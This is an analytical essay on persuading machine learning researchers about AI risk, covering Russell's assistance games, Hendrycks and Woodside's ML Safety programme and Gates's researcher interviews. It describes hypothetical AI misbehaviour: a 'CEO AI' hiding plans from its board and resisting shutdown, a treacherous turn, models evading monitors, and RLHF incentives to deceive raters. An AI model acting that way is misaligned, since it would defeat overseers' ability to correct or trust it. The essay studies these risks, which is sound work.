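# The Case for Making Machine Learning Researchers the Main Audience for AI Risk

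## The four possible audiences and Stuart Russell's appeal to AI researchers

Some scientists and philosophers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, or leave people permanently unable to control the systems they have built. In debates about how to prevent this, "AI risk" usually means that danger rather than the more ordinary harms of software. Anyone who wants others to take it seriously has to decide whom to persuade. The four main audiences are the general public, policymakers, the heads of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and machine learning (ML) researchers, who work in universities and companies and publish research on systems that learn from data. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley,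 has directed much of his effort at researchers. So have Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who wrote a series of posts called "Pragmatic AI Safety", and Vael Gates, who interviewed researchers about the risk.

A persuaded public can vote, protest and make the subject hard for politicians to ignore, but it plays no part in building models. Policymakers can fund research, make companies liable for damage or forbid a release. To write rules that work, however, they need someone to tell them what a safe system looks like and how to recognise one. Lab leaders have the most direct control because they decide what to train, when to release it and how much staff and computing power go to safety. They also answer to investors and watch their competitors, so even a convinced chief executive may change little. Researchers choose the problems, invent the methods, review one another's papers and train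 their successors. The labs depend on their labour, and politicians and journalists turn to them for expert opinion. But each researcher controls very little, because if one refuses a project, the employer can usually find another who will take it.

Advocates make two arguments to researchers, and one example illustrates both. Suppose a company makes an AI its chief executive and tells this "CEO AI" to maximise profit. The owners also want the firm to obey the law and keep its customers alive, but nobody wrote all of that into the instruction. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting a highly capable system to pursue what its designers intend. Adding a few more clauses to the instruction helps less than one might expect. Russell has explained why mathematically. If a system optimises over n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme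 values, and people may care a great deal about one of those.

A system with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being shut off or limited, which are called instrumental incentives. A CEO AI earns nothing once the board switches it off, so it has a reason to stop the board from doing that, perhaps by hiding plans the board would object to. More money and computing power would help it too. None of this requires a survival instinct. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides for a research audience from around the start of 2017, Russell illustrated the point with a robot sent out for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

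Persuasion can succeed to different degrees. A researcher may agree with both arguments but continue the same project, or may change their own work, as Russell did. He told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, ended with a chapter on the question "What if we succeed?". He then thought that dangerous systems were very far off and that the field would find ways to prevent the risks once they became visible. During a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, he came to think that a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least equal to people in every dimension, might be taking shape, and he began to work on how people could keep control of it. The most far-reaching result would be a change in the field's norms, so that reviewers, supervisors and employers expect attention to safety even from people who have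 never given extinction much thought. Surveys can measure agreement quite easily, but changes in norms matter more for what gets built and are much harder to trace to anyone's argument.

### The argument against the standard model

Russell wanted the field's norms to change, and in late 2014 he wrote a short essay for the online forum Edge, "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Gates later had ML researchers rate. He was replying to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* that the harm came from the mythology around AI and that worrying about autonomous algorithms was "a massive misdirection". Russell's title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as moonshine in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that nobody needed a proof of doom, only "a convincing argument pointing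 to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, presented the essay as encouraging researchers to rethink the goals of their research.

Russell wrote that AI research had always aimed at better decisions, regardless of what the decisions were for, and that the right response was to change the field's goals. He thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected. This is the closest the essay comes to ranking audiences. He claimed that this remedy was one for the field to apply, but not that researchers matter more than voters or governments.

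An open letter on research priorities followed within weeks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, dates *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) to October 2015 on its website, but CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) shows that the letter was already circulating on 11 January, backed by more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The institute now counts 11,251 signatures. The signatories observed that AI had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose" and recommended more research on making systems do what people want. In December 2015, AI Magazine, a journal of the field's scientific society, published the letter as a *Letter to the Editor* (2015) by Russell, Dietterich and colleagues. The same issue had a longer article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial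 Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with examples of what such research might be.

Russell gave the full argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and condensed it in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He uses "the standard model" to mean building machines that optimise an objective people fix in advance. A planning program gets a goal and a cost function, and a reinforcement learning system gets a reward function. Control theory, statistics and economics work similarly. Russell thinks the mistake was to apply a definition of human intelligence to machines. Under that definition, people are intelligent insofar as their actions achieve their objectives, which is reasonable because people are entitled to objectives of their own. He would instead define AI as machines that pursue our objectives. Since we can seldom state these completely and correctly, the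 machine has to remain uncertain what they are.

The book turns this into three principles. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell finds it odd that the field took so long to accept uncertainty about the objective, because AI researchers had accepted in the 1980s that a machine can be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions. He offers a technical reason why the first kind of uncertainty could look unimportant. If the machine can never get more evidence about the true objective, it can average over the possibilities and optimise the average, which reduces to the standard model. This averaging is no longer valid once the machine can learn more by watching people.

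Russell and his colleagues formalised the idea as an "assistance game" between a human and a robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a recent statement of it. Both players share a reward set by a parameter θ, which only the human observes. The robot holds a belief b about θ and updates it after each human action. The human's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b; θ), depends on the state of the world s, the robot's current belief and the true θ. The robot's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | s, b⁺, aᴴ), depends on the state, the updated belief b⁺ and the human action it has just seen. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected reward over time. Such solutions give the robot an incentive to ask questions before acting and the human an incentive to teach.

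Whether people have a θ at all is open to dispute. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no true utility function for the machine to estimate, and a machine that is unsure which function a person has still wrongly assumes that the person has one. This objection weakens the promise of *provably* beneficial machines more than the advice to build machines that accept correction. The paper itself treats Russell's framework as an improvement on a fixed target. Russell lists as open problems how a machine should weigh different people's preferences against one another and what it should do when preferences change.

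In the fourth edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), Russell and Peter Norvig also stopped assuming that the machine knows a fixed objective supplied by its designers. Students who have never read about the risk of extinction from AI may encounter this approach there.

Russell's appeal relies on an analogy with civil engineering. Near the end of his slides, he asked whether AI researchers could change how they define their field. He pointed out that civil engineers describe their job as designing bridges and see no need to add "that don't fall down", because standing up is part of what they mean by "bridge". On this view, safety should be part of every AI researcher's work rather than a speciality for some.

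An argument of this kind has to go to researchers because the fault, if it is one, is in how technical papers and textbooks state their problems, and neither a voter nor a minister can restate a reinforcement learning problem. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed assistance games with Russell, told Quanta Magazine, in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), that current methods put "a lot of burden on the designers" to foresee the consequences of the incentives they build in. Russell also expected that researchers would have to reach a technical consensus on designs for beneficial systems before policymakers could know which regulations made sense.

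Russell's standing also mattered, because he was criticising a definition that his own textbook had taught to the field. In *Book Review* (2020), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander called *Human Compatible* important partly "as an artifact", as evidence that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. The book that had previously filled that role, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was by a philosopher. In January 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which publishes AI Magazine, gave Russell a $25,000 prize. AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025) credits him with "leadership in creating the field of AI safety". Such standing gets an argument heard and makes it awkward to dismiss as the worry of outsiders, but it does not oblige anyone to adopt the programme.

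### "We can just switch it off"

Russell's slides list "reasons not to pay attention", with his answers. He doesn't name the colleagues he has in mind, so their objections appear in an opponent's words. He answers the claim that it will never happen by citing Rutherford and Szilard. Some compare the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, and he says the better comparison is spending billions to move humanity there with no plan for what to breathe. Some colleagues called the critics Luddites, and he asks whether fusion researchers are Luddites when they point out the need for containment. Others feared for their funding, and he mentions nuclear power and tobacco, which he thinks show what happens when industries keep quiet about risks.

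Most of these answers are analogies, and a sceptic could respond with other analogies. Russell has a better answer to the objection that people can always switch the machine off. His quick retort is that a superintelligent system would surely think of that too. A result that Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published in 2017 underlies this retort. A small calculation of the same form shows how it works. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it estimates has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it simply acts, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it shuts itself down, the value is 0. If it announces the plan and leaves the switch within reach, the owner, who knows which case is the real one, stops the bad action and allows the good one. The expected value is then 6, so the robot does best by leaving the switch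 alone.

The advantage comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. A robot certain that the action was good would gain nothing by waiting, which is why Russell regards a fixed objective as the source of the problem. The result also depends on the owner having reasonable judgement. If the owner pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to ignore the owner. So the objectors are partly right. People could switch off a machine of the kind Russell proposes, if they choose sensibly and someone builds one.

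### What the field took up

The appeal did well at winning agreement. Those who signed the 2015 letter included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever, all three founders of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who later became one of the best-known sceptics about extinction from AI. But a researcher could sign the letter in good conscience and change nothing. It never uses the word "extinction" and doesn't criticise the standard model.

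Fewer people changed their work. Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants by observing what they do, as one way to give machines human values. Assistance games grew out of it. In 2021 Hendrycks noted that inverse reinforcement learning had become neglected, but research on assistance games continued, much of it around Russell. In *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper, Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had explored only simple settings. They trained an assistant to help players build in the video game Minecraft without being told what the players wanted to build. They report that it greatly outperformed assistants trained by imitation, both with simulated partners and with real people. This is a real advance for the method, though the result is a long way from a general-purpose assistant. Russell had said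 in a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, that his side was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistant of this kind instead.

The industry had meanwhile moved to large language models, and Russell said in that talk that the standard model does not describe them. Developers train these models to imitate human text, not to optimise a fixed objective, and he thinks this is worse. People pursue goals, so the simplest way for a model to imitate them well is probably to have similar goals. The model would then pursue those goals for itself instead of helping people achieve them. His example was the chatbots that have tried to talk users into marriage, "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal". Bengio similarly suggested in a World Economic Forum podcast that models may acquire a drive for self-preservation from imitating us.

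Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject this line of reasoning in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction, and conclude that all six are flawed. They don't attribute any of the six to Russell, but his argument is similar. Researchers inside the labs also haven't settled what kind of thing a language model is. Some at Anthropic have considered treating AI systems as inflexible programs, as alien minds or as something like digital humans, and point out that the right approach to alignment differs a good deal between these views.

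But imitation is only one stage of training. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, often from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers determine the reward. This could be seen as a partial win for Russell, since the reward comes from human judgements rather than a formula that a programmer wrote beforehand. But Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF gives a model incentives to deceive, because it can gain reward by looking helpful to the rater. Russell's original complaint therefore still applies to much of how labs make language models.

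His own statements in 2026 fit that mixed picture. In January he described the newer reasoning models to Handelsblatt as language models combined with classical algorithms that work through many possible steps, closer to AGI than language models alone but probably still not enough. In October he went back to the standard model. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview he gave to the American technology publication The Information, he again blamed objectives that people cannot specify correctly, and told the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. He also said he regretted having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014. People had taken it to mean machines that know precisely what we want, which he considers unattainable. (By then he was also asking governments to certify models before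 release.)

The interview was prompted by OpenAI's decision to scrap a model, planned as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quotes Russell as saying, "I think it's about time." A company that withholds a product because it failed an alignment test is following a safety norm of some kind, which few would have predicted in 2014, but it isn't the norm Russell asked for. In his 2024 talk he had called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, like waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make its contents harmless. He wanted researchers to build systems that are safe by construction, whereas OpenAI built the model and then discovered that it was deceptive.

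## The case made in "Pragmatic AI Safety" and the ML Safety course

Russell asked researchers to build a different kind of machine, but Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside asked them to treat safety as one more property of the systems they already build, and to improve it the way they improve accuracy. In 2022, while Hendrycks was finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, the two began publishing "Pragmatic AI Safety" on forums where many readers already worried about AI risk. Much of their advice is about how to win over ML researchers who don't worry about it.

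### Why the authors wanted the whole field

In 2021 the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, covered one of Hendrycks's papers and printed his comments on it. He wrote that the open problems needed "the effort of thousands of researchers" and that over a third of the ML research community should work on safety. He later went through the papers at that year's NeurIPS, a major ML conference, and found that about 2 per cent concerned safety, so he was asking for more than a fifteenfold increase. In his view, systems become safe through many small improvements, more than a few people with the right motives could produce. A large field would also make safety methods cheaper, so companies would be more likely to use them.

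*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses the Boeing 737 MAX to explain why Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) didn't expect markets or governments to make machine learning safe on their own. Boeing took shortcuts on safety to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. According to the paper, robust rules almost always come after a catastrophe, so they can't prevent the first one. A strong research community could improve on this by giving regulators tested methods to require. But the example also weakens the paper's case, because commercial pressure prevailed even though aviation has one of the strongest safety cultures of any industry.

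Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted the safety community to spread its people over many lines of research. They compared concentrating on one line to investing everything in the option with the highest expected return, which loses everything if that option fails. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), replied that the analogy was mistaken. Investors diversify because they will give up some expected return for a less variable outcome, whereas people trying to prevent extinction want its probability as low as possible. Nanda argued that the choice should depend on how much each extra person adds. If the hundredth person on a popular problem achieves less than the first few on a neglected one, people should spread out. If a method is useless until it is fully mature, they may do better to concentrate on one. He thought a diverse portfolio was probably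 right because of what the community would learn from it, but that this was far from obvious. His objection also applies to recruitment, since a call for thousands of people makes most sense if there are many problems on which an extra person still helps.

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted ML researchers because of the field's record. Its members had taught machines to colour photographs, predict how proteins fold and beat people at poker. They did this by turning a vague goal into a small problem with a dataset and a score, which many groups then competed to raise. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that the field's institutions are flawed. In an experiment at NeurIPS in 2014, two committees judged the same papers separately, and each rejected 57 per cent of what the other accepted. Chance would have given 77.5 per cent. They trust the scores instead, but some parts of safety are hard to score.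 In the fifth post of the series, they list the criticism that research on honest AI gets models to lie in contrived situations and doesn't study the lies they tell under realistic conditions.

New methods in ML regularly make old ones obsolete, in episodes that "Pragmatic AI Safety" calls tsunamis. Almost nothing used for language processing before BERT, a Google model from 2018, was still relevant by 2022, and deep learning had also displaced much of earlier computer vision. The series argues that someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that was still useful in 2022, but could have built a lasting dataset or recruited students who would by then be professors with students of their own. On this argument, people, datasets and safety culture are better investments than any particular method. Elsewhere, however, the series notes that most leading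 researchers of the earlier period lost their lead when deep learning arrived, because their skills didn't transfer. People recruited now may likewise remain in the field but have little influence after the next such change.

Influence in the field is also very unequal. Hendrycks and Woodside looked at 26,381 researchers who had led a paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020, and found that 1 per cent of them received 35.5 per cent of the citations. Experiments on the most advanced systems were becoming so expensive that a very small number of people would decide what to try. Nobody could say who, but they might include many of the top researchers of 2022. Most of those researchers were said to be unsympathetic to safety, a claim based mainly on Hendrycks's own experience because he knew of no recent survey. How much say such people still have over what companies build is a separate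 question. Hendrycks and Woodside doubted that money would change their minds, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had all kept university posts when industry would have paid more for their time. They wanted instead to persuade people at the top, including in China, and to help those who already cared about safety to get there.

### Interesting problems before philosophy

Many ML researchers were dismissive of talk of alignment, and Hendrycks and Woodside thought that anyone who opened with superintelligence would lose standing and might harm the cause. Hendrycks told the Alignment Newsletter that he would not rely on "alignment philosophy arguments". He planned instead to offer interesting problems and try to make safety work prestigious. He and Woodside advised others to contribute much more than they complained, counting only what ML researchers would recognise as contributions.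 In practice this meant defining a problem, finding a way to measure progress on it, and paying for prizes and workshops, so that a doctoral student could start work without first settling questions about the future of humanity. Russell's open letter had won agreement from people who then carried on as before, and Hendrycks hoped to change what people worked on whether or not they agreed.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks wrote with three co-authors from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley, is an example of this method. It presents four problems: robustness (withstanding attacks and rare events), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment, and "external safety" (using ML to protect the setting in which AI systems are run, for instance against hackers). Hendrycks said that they had avoided the term "AGI", which he called a "nonstarter" for most academics, and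 had either left existential risk implicit or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. The paper illustrates how a system might learn to hide its behaviour with two examples: Volkswagen, which designed cars to evade emissions monitors, and digital organisms that evolved to play dead when they were being monitored. It ends with the comparison to bridges that Russell had used in his slides.

Readers of the newsletter got the rest of the motivation.

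| Problem | Example in the paper | Reason Hendrycks gave in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden functions in a model | A face-recognition lock that admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery | Helps avoid a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it |
| Adversarial robustness | Malware that someone has altered to get past a detector | Keeps a powerful system from exploiting errors in its stated objective |
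| Anomaly detection | Warning the operators of a hazardous system | Can reveal engineered microorganisms and deceptive or rogue AI |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on power grids | Makes it harder for powerful models to spread, which might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

The reasons given in the paper are genuine, and each would justify some research by itself, but some would still call the tactic less than candid. Hendrycks did disclose it under his own name, though only to people who already followed AI safety. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside revisited many of the same problems, this time discussing extinction openly, and explained that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to that discussion. By June of that year, Hendrycks and Mazeika were writing openly to researchers about existential risk in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). The earlier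 paper is most open to criticism in its appendix, which rates problems by how far they reduce "permanent catastrophes". Readers who don't know which catastrophes are meant can't judge the ratings. The tactic's success is also hard to interpret, because someone may work on a safety problem out of interest and still think the worry about extinction absurd.

Such recruits may drift towards work that is publishable but irrelevant. Something similar had already happened with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. By 2021 they were among the ten most popular topics at leading conferences. But Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that most of this research assumed an attacker who could change an image only very slightly, a limit that real attackers have no reason to respect.

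Hendrycks and Woodside accept that the danger is greater when people aren't motivated by concern about extinction. They say that researchers and grant-makers who do care about extinction must keep looking after the field and checking that its work stays relevant. That is sensible, but it leaves the large field dependent on a group that was supposedly too small for the job. It also assumes that these grant-makers have enough influence to steer the field, while Hendrycks and Woodside themselves say that most money for academic research comes from government agencies.

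### Capabilities externalities

Thousands of new safety researchers could do harm if their work made AI systems more powerful. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for cases where research meant to improve a safety measure also makes the model more capable in general. In their view, greater capability can help or harm safety, so a safety researcher who increases it can't be sure of having reduced overall risk.

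Anomaly detection, for example, requires a model to flag inputs unlike those it was trained on. Researchers often score a detector by the probability that it ranks a random anomaly above a random ordinary input, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Models that classify ordinary photographs more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher can therefore raise the safety score just by building a better classifier, which the rest of the field would have done anyway.

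Let f(c) be the safety score that models with capability c usually reach. If a new method produces a model with capability c′ and safety score s′, its distinct contribution to safety is s′ − f(c′). Suppose that classifiers with 80 per cent accuracy usually score 75 on anomaly detection and those with 84 per cent accuracy usually score 78. A method that reaches 78 at 80 per cent accuracy has gained three points for safety, while one that reaches 78 at 84 per cent has gained none. Hendrycks and Woodside estimated that, on the real trend, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88, so better classifiers alone won't solve anomaly detection.

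Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report both how much a method improves the safety score and how it affects standard measures of capabilities, such as accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs or reward in Atari games. They say more cautious researchers should aim for no gain in capabilities at all. This rule matters to the case for a mass audience because Hendrycks and Woodside think that safety research that advances capabilities is not safe to hand to a large community.

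Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the dangers of such models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on now, and that others will supply better models without their help. Deciding what the rule should exclude is harder. RLHF partly achieved what Russell had wanted, but it looks doubtful as safety work because users prefer smarter models. Anything that makes a model reliable also makes it easier to sell, and a test of accuracy won't detect that effect. Hendrycks and Woodside admit that companies are more likely to deploy systems that look safe, but think this matters much less than direct work on capabilities. If they are right, a strict rule could deprive researchers of some useful methods in return for a small delay.

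### Safety culture and the other audiences

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "safety culture" to mean the attitudes and beliefs that a system's makers hold about safety. They take the idea from research on industrial accidents, and cite the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety culture is the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. Accidents in complex systems seldom have a single root cause. Tight deadlines, a weak safety team and alarms that operators have learned to ignore may all contribute. So Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is a mistake to demand that every researcher show how a paper will directly prevent a catastrophe. A paper may also help by changing what colleagues expect of one another.

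The case is difficult to test. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that nobody can run a randomised trial of what prevents extinction, so they rely on what has worked in other high-risk industries. But nuclear power and air traffic control also have licences and inspectors, so their records can't show how much safety comes from persuading the people who design the systems.

The authors do not claim that researchers are the only audience worth having. They call their approach complementary to existing ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe policy and governance work as "integral to safe deployment". Hendrycks and Woodside also think that public demand for safety could help, as long as campaigners don't turn the research community against it. That condition is the closest they come to ranking audiences, because they would want a campaign toned down if it would lose them the goodwill of researchers.

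### The course and its students

The ML Safety course teaches this programme online. Hendrycks created it at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit he leads, and Woodside helped. It covers robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", the new name for external safety, and ties them together with a formula from risk analysis:

Risk = vulnerability × exposure × hazard

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. For example, a wet floor is a hazard. People who heed the warning sign are less exposed to it, and the young are less vulnerable than the old if they fall. Similarly, robustness is meant to make AI systems less vulnerable, monitoring to reduce exposure, and alignment to make the model itself less hazardous. Systemic safety deals with dangers in the surroundings, such as hackers or leaders who make rash decisions.

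Soon after the course was released, an oil and gas engineer who had never worked in ML reviewed it in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer welcomed the methods of safety engineering but doubted that techniques for image classifiers would work on much more powerful systems, and couldn't see what forecasting or cyberdefence had to do with the central problem. The reviewer also suspected that making a classifier robust was just another way of making it better. Woodside, whose replies appear in the review, answered that robust models tend to be less accurate, which helps show why he and Hendrycks prefer measurement to intuition.

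The reviewer's main complaint was that the course never explained concretely how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Woodside replied that this part was unfinished. A commenter suggested that the course also had to serve people who wanted only the technical content, and that too much about extinction might put them off. The reviewer thought that in that case it might be better to drop the chapter than to quote famous people without engaging with the arguments. One would expect this weakness in a course that puts problems before philosophy, because a student can learn the techniques and still be unable to say why they should matter for extinction.

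In the summer of 2022 the centre ran ML Safety Scholars, a programme that paid students to take the course after some weeks of general ML. Woodside, who managed it, reported that more than 450 people applied and just over 100 got in. The stipend was $4,500 for nine weeks, and most graduates said they could not have taken part without it. Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out, some for personal reasons and others because of the workload or plagiarism. In an anonymous survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it less important. Even if none of the dropouts changed their minds, the 44 make up 42 per cent of everyone who finished or left.

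These figures are weak evidence about working researchers. About 85 per cent of those who completed the programme were still undergraduates, although a quarter had used ML in a job. Ninety per cent had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI risk. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety. The centre had advertised on forums used by such people, and Woodside wrote afterwards that he should have included more arguments against the risk. The programme tested whether sympathetic students would become more committed, which matters for the plan to bring safety-minded people to the top of the field, but it did not test whether a sceptical professor would change direction. Woodside said the real test would be what the students went on to do, and planned to survey them again the following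 spring.

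## What has changed researchers' minds

Most of the students on Woodside's programme had encountered concerns about AI risk before they enrolled. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, raised these concerns with 97 working ML researchers in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and other people recommended the remaining five. Their median age was 30, and 38 were doctoral students. Three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

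### How researchers answered the two arguments

Gates described progress from the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 to GPT-3, a language model that could write some text and code, and asked whether AI would ever be able to do every human job. Seventy-three people said at some point that it would, though only about a third of them expected it within 50 years.

Gates next described the CEO AI, in a version that also had instructions to try not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Gates then asked the interviewees to judge the claim that highly intelligent systems will "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous, along with a similar claim about instrumental incentives.

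Gates and a colleague, Maheen Shermohammed, later published an analysis in which they coded 55 people as finding the alignment argument valid and 40 as not. Two gave no answer. They used a generous rule, counting anyone who ever called the argument valid as accepting it. Fifty-eight people called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both. If those people had been counted as rejecting the argument, no more than 37 would have counted as accepting it. Opinion on instrumental incentives was also divided.

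The most common objection to the alignment argument was that people would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, although this category included very different remarks. Others said that humans have alignment problems too, that companies would test systems before releasing them, that nobody would write such a dangerous objective, or that alignment need not be perfect. When asked about instrumental incentives, interviewees usually replied that designers would avoid creating them and that people or other AI systems would supervise. Seventeen interviewees worried more about people misusing AI.

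Many of these objectors accept that the problem could arise but predict that engineers will deal with it. Explaining the CEO AI more clearly would not settle this disagreement, which is about how well the field will behave. Later events have given some support to both sides. When OpenAI scrapped a deceptive model in 2026, testing had worked as the objectors expected, but ordinary development had produced the deception.

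Gates asked 55 people whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were open to it. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined often said they had other priorities or the wrong skills. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates the interest among researchers generally.

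### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees and got answers from 82. Forty-two of them, or 51 per cent, said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve, or 15 per cent, said it had caused them to do something new at work. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2023) found it strange that none of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. This may be partly because 42 people were never asked about their interest. Still, none of the 13 who had sounded interested reported doing anything new, which suggests that interest expressed in an interview does not reliably predict what someone will do.

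Accepting the arguments didn't predict a later effect either. The best predictor was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Of the 58 who answered that question, 24 said they had. They were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), and nobody who had answered "no" reported a new action at work.

The follow-up is encouraging, but it can't show how much the arguments achieved. Gates had no control group, such as similar researchers who spent an hour discussing some other aspect of AI. The answers were self-reports sent to the interviewer. They also don't show what changed, since a researcher who became more sceptical because of the interview could truthfully report a lasting effect. One person did most of the coding, without blinding, and Gates didn't systematically check it.

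Two patterns in the interviews could help in choosing which researchers to approach. In Gates's sample, those who accepted both arguments had more influential publications on average and tended to work at higher-ranked universities, whereas Hendrycks had believed that most leading researchers were unsympathetic to safety. The sample included so many doctoral students that it provides little evidence about the few people at the very top. Gates also concluded that believing AGI will happen is "approximately a prerequisite" for worrying about it. When the analysts assigned each person a single forecast, nobody in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text, fell into the group expecting AGI within 50 years, though the interviews took place about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

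### Which arguments researchers preferred

Gates and Collin Burns then ran a pilot to find out what ML researchers would like to read. They paid authors from the main conferences to take a survey of about five hours, and 28 completed it. Participants rated introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's co-authors on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, did best, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by the ML researcher Sam Bowman. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" was fifth, roughly level with a piece by John Schulman of OpenAI. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI risk tend to admire, did poorly. Participants complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for evidence and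 for authors who worked in AI.

This seems to give only limited support to Hendrycks's policy of offering problems before philosophy, because Gates and Burns measured whether researchers liked a text, and they may like one because it doesn't challenge them. Commenters pointed out that Steinhardt barely argues for existential risk and discusses AI risk mainly in part of the last of his four posts. One guessed that a typical researcher would read him and carry on as before, whereas someone who had watched Gates's talk would at least know that alignment was a field.

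Another commenter suspected that the ranking reflected the authors' status, and suggested showing the same texts under different names. Gates agreed that status probably mattered. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample because Gates is not an AI researcher, though the participants knew Gates was running the survey.

By the end, eight of the 28 seemed interested in alignment, six of them fairly and two very, while another two seemed actively annoyed. Gates thought this ratio "not great" and wanted better numbers before expanding the survey. Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher who had discussed the subject with more than 100 academics by 2022, reported a similar experience. Technical discussion interested them more than alarm did, and explaining the problem was better received than trying to convert them. He also found academics becoming more open to the subject, perhaps as much because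 of progress in AI as because of how anyone presented it.

### Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered individual calls to experienced ML professionals. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it spoke to 311 of them, usually once, for an average of 37 minutes. The calls covered catastrophic risk, research directions close to the person's own work, and jobs or funding. Arkose reported that 78 per cent said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

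The 78 per cent covers only the 52 per cent of people called who gave feedback, or about 126 of 162 people. If everyone else was unmoved, the share falls to 41 per cent of those called. The true figure is probably between the two, but both rely on what people said immediately after the call, when they could report an intention more easily than a change. "Accelerated" can also describe a modest effect. In an earlier appeal for money, Arkose said that bringing a professor's involvement forward by one to three months would be a great outcome. Arkose also sent a form after six months and reported that people had taken concrete steps, but it kept much of its analysis private.

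The people Arkose called had also partly selected themselves. It wrote to between 200 and 500 professionals a week, and 2.3 per cent responded. If every response had led to a call, 1,000 invitations would have produced about 23 calls and between nine and 18 people who felt that their involvement had accelerated. That could still be worthwhile if a few of them went on to run laboratories or train students, but Hendrycks wanted thousands of researchers. The 97 per cent or more who never replied may be harder to persuade.

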